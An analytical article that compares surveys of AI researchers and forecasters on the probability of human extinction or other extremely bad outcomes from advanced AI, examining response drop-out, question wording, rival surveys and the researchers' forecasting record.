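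Drop-out is a better possible explanation for the change. In 2022 about a quarter of respondents never answered the five-outcome question, compared with 3% in 2023. If all the people who didn't answer in 2022 were unworried, that year's share would have been about 36%, close to the 2023 figure. Some of the apparent change of mind may therefore come from a difference in who stayed long enough to answer.

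### The group at 50% or more

Neither the 2025 paper nor the AI Impacts page gives the 2023 share of respondents at 50% or more, the group whose growth from 3% to 9% Grace found notable. Anyone could calculate it from the public, anonymised answers. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces open-source code by Tom Adamczewski for analysing those answers.

The published figures do set a limit. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%, so 20% were in between. If *x* is the share who gave 50% or more, the lowest mean these figures allow, in percentage points, is

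0.20 × 5 + (0.38 − *x*) × 10 + *x* × 50 = 4.8 + 40*x*.

The actual mean was 9, so *x* can't have been much above 10%, and it would be that high only if everyone had given the lowest answer their group allowed. If the people at the top instead averaged 70%, and the others who gave at least 10% averaged between 15% and 18%, which is roughly what the 2022 figures imply, then *x* would be about 2% to 4%, near its 2016 level.

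This is an estimate, but it suggests that most of the rise Grace noticed had disappeared by the following year. The mean for the worst outcome also fell, from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. It had been 9% in 2016 and 7% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, so 2022 looks like an unusually pessimistic year.

### The extinction questions barely moved

The 2023 survey repeated the two questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment and added a version with a time limit.

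| Cause named in the question | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Share giving at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | Not asked | 14.4% | 41% |

The 2023 survey gives no good reason to think that fear of extinction itself had declined. The general question's mean rose slightly, but it should have dropped to around 10% if researchers had become a third less worried about extinction, as the means on the five-outcome question might suggest. The 2022 figure is based on only 149 answers, but its margin of error of about 4 points is too small to hide a drop of that size.

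The question with a time limit is useful for comparing surveys. Its mean answer was only 1.8 points lower than for the same question without one, so respondents seem to have expected most of the danger to come within the next century.

### Surveys by other teams

The closest comparison is the 2019 survey, in which 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part. Their median probability was 20% for an "extremely good" outcome and 2% for an "extremely bad" one. The 2% may be lower than the 5% in Grace's analysis partly because the 2019 survey defined machine intelligence more loosely, and people might reasonably think a less powerful machine is less likely to cause an extreme outcome.

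Grace and colleagues also compare their results with two surveys from 2022. In the first, Michael and colleagues asked researchers who published at computational linguistics conferences whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed. The similarity to the 38% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in 2023 means little, because the questions differ. "Plausible" has no fixed probability, so two people who both put the risk at 5% could give opposite answers. A nuclear war could also leave most people alive. Finally, a question about decisions made by AI doesn't clearly cover a disaster that people cause with its help.

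In the second, Karger and colleagues asked specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests) for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
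| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' result is compatible with 5%, because the group was small and its interval reaches 10%. The date limit probably explains little of the difference, since a 100-year limit barely changed the answers in 2023. The restriction to extinction may matter more, since AI Impacts also counted permanent disempowerment.

The superforecasters' estimates are much harder to reconcile with those of the machine learning researchers. Their median was about 0.4%, compared with the researchers' 5%, and even the top of their interval is far below 5%. The superforecasters have shown skill at forecasting and the researchers know the technology, but neither group has a record of predicting extinctions.

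### What worries researchers most

The largest of these surveys appears to contradict AI Impacts' findings. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) gives the number as 4,260 and reports that they were surveyed in the summer of 2024. Of the respondents, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

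The team also asked researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the written answers by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from these answers that the researchers' main worries are about things other than existential threat.

Both sets of results can be true, because a question about someone's greatest worry doesn't measure their other worries. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well answer "misinformation", which is already happening. The respondents in 2023 had similar priorities. Of these, 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The London result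 is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't show that they think the risk is negligible.

Grace considers the London survey weaker than her own in most respects. She notes in AI Impacts' FAQ that its response rate was 4%, that the team chose the survey population in a way outsiders can't check, and that they apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. She has a stake in the comparison, but the difference in response rates is large.

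Who answers can matter far more than the exact wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University using a close variant of the general extinction question. Before the event the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend an event about existential risk are not a neutral sample, but the surveys also differed in other ways. The organisers changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years later.

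*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of giving AI models the same question, word for word. These models learn from human writing, including arguments about this risk, so their output is not an independent opinion.

### Results since 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's (2025) question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results should be out soon, and the FAQ repeated this in October. AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. The results would help settle whether 2022 or 2023 was the exception.

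Opinion about the pace of AI may have shifted since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster. The questions and samples differ, so the increase is at most weak evidence of a shift, and researchers can want to slow down for reasons other than fear of extinction.

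### Does a question about extinction create the worry?

Scientific American reported a more basic criticism, that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Critics also say that focusing on speculative disasters distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Some features of the survey count against this criticism. The five-outcome question mentions extinction only as an example of the worst outcome and also lists an equally extreme good one, yet the median probability given to the worst outcome is 5%. Grace writes in the FAQ that half of the 2023 respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Comparing the two halves' answers would directly test the criticism.

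But the means give the critics some support. In 2023, respondents gave a mean of 9% to all extremely bad outcomes but 16.2% to extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, a wider mismatch than in 2022. Asking about one disaster by itself probably raised the mean considerably, but it doesn't seem to have created the concern, because most respondents had already given extremely bad outcomes at least 5% on the question with five outcomes.

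### Percentages and very small odds

Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment with college graduates. Some of them saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

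Grace replies in the FAQ that, as far as she knows, only this one experiment has found the effect, and nobody has shown that it applies to people with quantitative training. Her best reply is to ask why the answers given after the examples should be more reliable. An example of 1 in 300,000 may pull answers down just as a percentage box pulls them up, and the experiment can't show which number is closer to what people believe.

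Her last argument is weaker. She says that if examples of rare events changed people's minds, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should have come across such examples and lowered their estimates. In fact, their median for extinction or disempowerment was 9%, compared with 5% among people who had given the subject little thought. But worried people have more reason to think about AI risk, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere, and people can read about AI without seeing its risks compared with those of rare events.

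The experiment leaves real doubt about what a figure like 5% measures. AI Impacts could reduce that doubt fairly easily by showing the same examples to a random half of the respondents in its next survey.

### The researchers' forecasting record

Grace and colleagues acknowledge signs that their respondents are not accurate forecasters. In 2023, people asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The combined forecast for HLMI was 2047. The combined forecast for the automation of all occupations was 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

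Forecasts for particular tasks have also moved in both directions. For 15 of 18 tasks that appeared in the 2016 survey, later respondents gave later dates than the 2016 group had. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to prove publishable theorems routinely shortly before 2047, and to solve a long-standing open math problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, shortly after that year.

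A sign that these dates were too late came within a year. In April 2024, the AI Index, an annual report on AI progress, still placed AI behind people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, as Grace and colleagues note, the AI system AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Olympiad problems have known solutions, so this was an easier test than the two research milestones, and the dates near 2047 were midpoints of wide ranges.

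Respondents answered the five-outcome question on the assumption that HLMI exists, with no date given, so their estimates of danger need not be as unreliable as their late or inconsistent dates for its arrival. Someone can be twenty years out on when HLMI arrives and still be right about what happens afterwards.

Errors about timing don't show whether an estimate of danger should rise or fall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, which is a reason to raise the estimate, especially for anyone who was counting on decades of preparation. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the respondents' expected date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, while their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell.

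Events will not easily settle the matter either. If HLMI arrives and humanity survives, a forecaster who had said 5% will have given survival a 95% chance, and one who had said 0.38% will have given it 99.62%. The second probability is only 1.05 times the first, so survival would be almost no evidence that the second forecast was better.

Grace defends using such guesses on two grounds. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and the answers refute this even if the forecasts are inaccurate. This argument is sound, because the survey is used only as a record of opinion. Second, she argues that decisions about AI depend on guesses about the future anyway, and that many informed people's guesses are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. That is a reason to consult researchers, but it can't show whether 5% or 0.38%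 is closer to the truth. Grace recommends treating the figures as rough estimates, and says the better response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis of the risks rather than action based on the exact numbers.
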